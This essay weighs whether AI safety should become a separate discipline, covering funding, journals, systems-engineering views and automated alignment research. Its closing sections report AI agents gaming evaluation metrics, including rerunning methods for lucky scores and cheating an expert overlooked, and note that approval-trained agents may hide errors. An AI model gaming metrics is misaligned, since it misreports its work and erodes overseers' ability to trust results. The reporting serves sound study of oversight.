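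The case for separate careers has changed. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. Researchers at companies have a different problem. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, which discouraged people from starting work they might not be allowed to publish. If this one account is typical, many safety researchers need independence from their employers more than from computer science, and an ordinary computer science department could give them that.

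Transformer reports that a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, pays for many of the programmes that train alignment researchers, including MATS. Coefficient Giving, the best known of these donors and also Transformer's main funder, had spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024. If these donors changed their priorities, several programmes could close at once, whereas a university can keep offering a degree after a donor leaves.

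Research funding has begun to broaden. The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners have put together £27 million for alignment research, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI. They chose 60 projects, in fields including mathematics and economics, from more than 800 applications. But grants may not solve the training problem, since they did not solve it in nanotechnology.

### Safety as ordinary engineering

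Some engineers think a discipline devoted to aligning AI models would be working on the wrong problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call the alignment of opaque models intractable and want engineers to build systems that remain safe when the AI inside them fails. In a self-driving car, for example, engineers would treat the AI that recognises objects as untrusted and have a separate guard check its output while the car is moving. They would also write an assurance case, a documented argument for why the whole system is safe. Safety specialists would have to work closely with the designers of the rest of the system.

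This approach is hardest to apply to the systems that worry safety researchers most. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is difficult to specify or check when a general-purpose agent does office work or research. The guard may also need AI, and someone would then have to show that the guard is reliable, which is close to the problem of scalable oversight. Bloomfield and Rushby also considered human-level AI remote in October 2025, a view that is harder to defend now that AI agents carry out research.

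Others want to reconnect AI safety with older safety engineering. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed research, recommends this instead of viewing AI safety primarily through existential risk. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on Nancy Leveson's approach to system safety, which covers organisations as well as machines.

The forum essay *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, by someone who works at a software company, argues that every organisation using AI needs safety specialists. Airlines have their own safety staff even though Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. Guidance that US regulators issued in 2011 requires banks to have informed people challenge the quantitative models they use, even those built by outside vendors.

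These examples support spreading the jobs widely, but they do not count against a separate discipline. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* observes that aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity each developed a specialised science. A bank can hire someone to challenge its models only if that person has learned how somewhere. Jobs across many industries could even help AI safety become a discipline, as drug companies' demand for staff helped bioinformatics become one.

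### A narrow canon or a wider field

A new journal influences what a field's students read, and the Alignment Journal has started with a narrow scope. In the comments on *An Alignment Journal*, one of its organisers explained that they needed a good editor for a subject to review it well, and that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning". The worry is sensible, but early exclusions can last because a journal's readers later become its referees.

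The organisers also said they did not yet plan to publish replications, although Navaie considers the lack of independent verification one of the field's main gaps. According to its later statement of scope, in *The Alignment Journal*, the journal welcomes refutations of published results, so it might accept a failed replication but probably not a successful one.

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) describes a field deeply divided between people who study how models behave and people who study what models represent internally. It recommends using both approaches, because methods that are too similar can miss the same faults. Transformer cites researchers who fear that a close-knit community may see what it expects to see. They compare studies of scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own goals) to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when hopeful scientists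 read too much into the animals' behaviour.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose much broader boundaries, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on bias and privacy would count as much as work on catastrophes. They care about the definition because a discipline's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. They also oppose treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

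The neighbouring groups currently have little to do with one another. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that when safety and ethics papers mention the other field at all, they usually do so in passing. Kolt and colleagues say their legal methods should complement other approaches to alignment, but they already call legal alignment a field of research. If alignment researchers leave little room for law in their journals and courses, lawyers may build their own institutions.

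It may still be too early to combine these fields. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three aims: making AI reliable at its tasks, giving it good social judgement, and preventing it from taking control. The paper calls Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unification premature because data on who works with whom, such as theirs, cannot show whether these aims conflict. For example, a model that refuses a harmful order may have good social judgement, but a developer worried about losing control may want a model that never resists people.

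Nanotechnology is another reason for caution about a very wide field, since many people who fitted its definition did not need one another's results. Similarly, a lawyer and a machine-learning engineer can both reduce harm from AI without working together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition may help governments decide whom to consult, but it would be a poor basis for a curriculum. A small common core would be easier to teach, and hybrid positions would keep it in contact with law, security and social science.

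### Four possible outcomes

The older fields suggest four ways AI safety could develop, each with different early signs.

| Outcome | Nearest precedent | Hiring | Authorship | Curricula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent field | Science and technology studies at Cornell | Universities or public institutes offer lasting posts in AI safety, and safety researchers choose the candidates | Safety researchers lead papers and keep working together when they change employers | Different universities teach the same core |
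| Service to a stronger parent | Bioinformatics core facilities | Companies hire safety testers who report to product teams | Safety staff appear in the middle of long author lists | Short courses teach people to run standard tests |
| Absorption by one parent | Cognitive science, largely within psychology | Machine-learning groups fill safety posts without asking for safety training | Safety researchers write mainly with other machine-learning researchers | Safety becomes a module in machine-learning degrees |
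| Label that lasts as long as its funding | Nanotechnology | Short-term posts follow calls for grants | Established researchers put "safety" in their titles but keep the same co-authors | Courses open and close with grants |

Changes in authorship would probably appear first, because a paper takes months while a new post or degree can take years. Tracking whether people who have written one safety paper write another, and with whom, would be more informative than counting safety papers, because the count could rise in all four outcomes.

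Absorption could be a success if every machine-learning engineer learned to build safer systems. Some founders of bioinformatics hoped for something similar in biology. But machine-learning researchers would then decide which safety questions matter, and they might neglect work on law or ethics. The weakness of service is that a product team can overrule testers who report to it. The banking guidance is meant to prevent this by requiring a check independent of the people who built the model.

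The field could also split. For instance, interpretability might become an ordinary part of machine learning, while companies treat pre-release testing as a service.

### Faster change and private models

Bioinformaticians had decades to build their institutions, but an AI model can be out of date within a year. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told *Transformer* that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. A student who starts a six-year doctorate now will finish in about 2032. Founding a degree programme makes little sense for someone who expects human-level AI within two years.

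Others expect much slower change. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, and Narayanan expects its transformative effects to take decades. The older fields are a better guide on that timescale, though Narayanan emphasizes making society more resilient.

A discipline can survive rapid change if some of its knowledge outlasts particular machines. Bioinformaticians still use the principle behind the 1970 method for aligning sequences, although the machines that read DNA have changed completely. It is less clear how much of AI safety will last this well. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have to revise benchmarks as more capable models make the tasks too easy to be useful tests. Even so, some institutions can form quickly. The Alignment Journal's organisers hope eventually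 to publish papers within about a month of receiving them.

Private control of the main instruments is harder to get around. Universities could build their own cheap probe microscopes, but they cannot build the largest AI models. Transformer estimates that a frontier model in 2025 required over 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars.

Small models can partly substitute for a company's newest ones. Chen and colleagues developed their safety methods on small open-weight models, using one processor for about 30 minutes per attempt, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But they also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and only Anthropic could allow that experiment. In 60 hours, Sonnet found training data that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released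 Opus 4.8. University researchers can therefore invent methods and test them on small models, but they need a company's permission to test them on its newest models. Joint posts could give them that access, as long as the company cannot veto what the holders publish.

### When AI does the research

None of the older fields had to decide whom to train while machines were learning to do part of the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers was limiting progress on alignment. They had AI agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by not having correct answers to train on. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

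In the later study by Chen and colleagues, four agents surveyed the literature on one of the ten problems, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model. The agents could read one another's results and reuse one another's code. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers or use benchmark data, and another copy of Claude checked their code before each run.

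A separate evaluator scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the model scored 0.6 before training and 0.9 afterwards, the method closed 0.75 of the gap. The evaluator combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gaps on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

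On all ten problems, the agents' top-ranked method also improved performance on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing usually also reduced bad behaviour in longer conversations where another AI tried to provoke it.

The 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. Much of that difference comes from comparing the agents' best work with the average human idea, since the agents' best method was only 20% better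 than the best human proposal.

Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors that trained the models, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. For problems with good benchmarks, AI safety may therefore need fewer people to invent and try out training methods.

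The agents still relied on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though the researchers tried this only once. Methods developed against a single benchmark did not work well on others, so each problem needed several good benchmarks. If the agents mostly improve on what is already in the literature, they could reinforce a narrow canon.

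*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that automation will make research harder to check. Agents trained to win human approval are likely to make mistakes that people don't notice. Their results may also share hidden errors. Suppose that five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all five miss it because they share a false assumption, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 20. Someone has to recognise that the assumption is false, and five agents running the same model may be unlikely to do so.

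Experts can miss problems too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run by Arcadia Impact's alignment team in which a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Usually the agent had rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. They used Claude to look for cheating by Claude, and acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to hide it.

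AI may eventually do much of the judging as well. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using automated researchers to test and improve the methods for evaluating AI research. In the *TASTE* study, experienced researchers were still better than the best model at choosing between safety proposals, but models might catch up before a profession built on that advantage had trained its first students.

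People would still need a reason to trust the AI judges. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most sciences can correct an error after it causes trouble, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This is a reason to train people who can check such assessments independently, though few may be needed.

Those people will need practice at judging experiments. Researchers usually learn this by running their own experiments and seeing them fail, but agents can now do many of the experiments that beginners would have started with. A training programme might have to pay students to do some of that work themselves, even when an agent could do it for $4 an hour.
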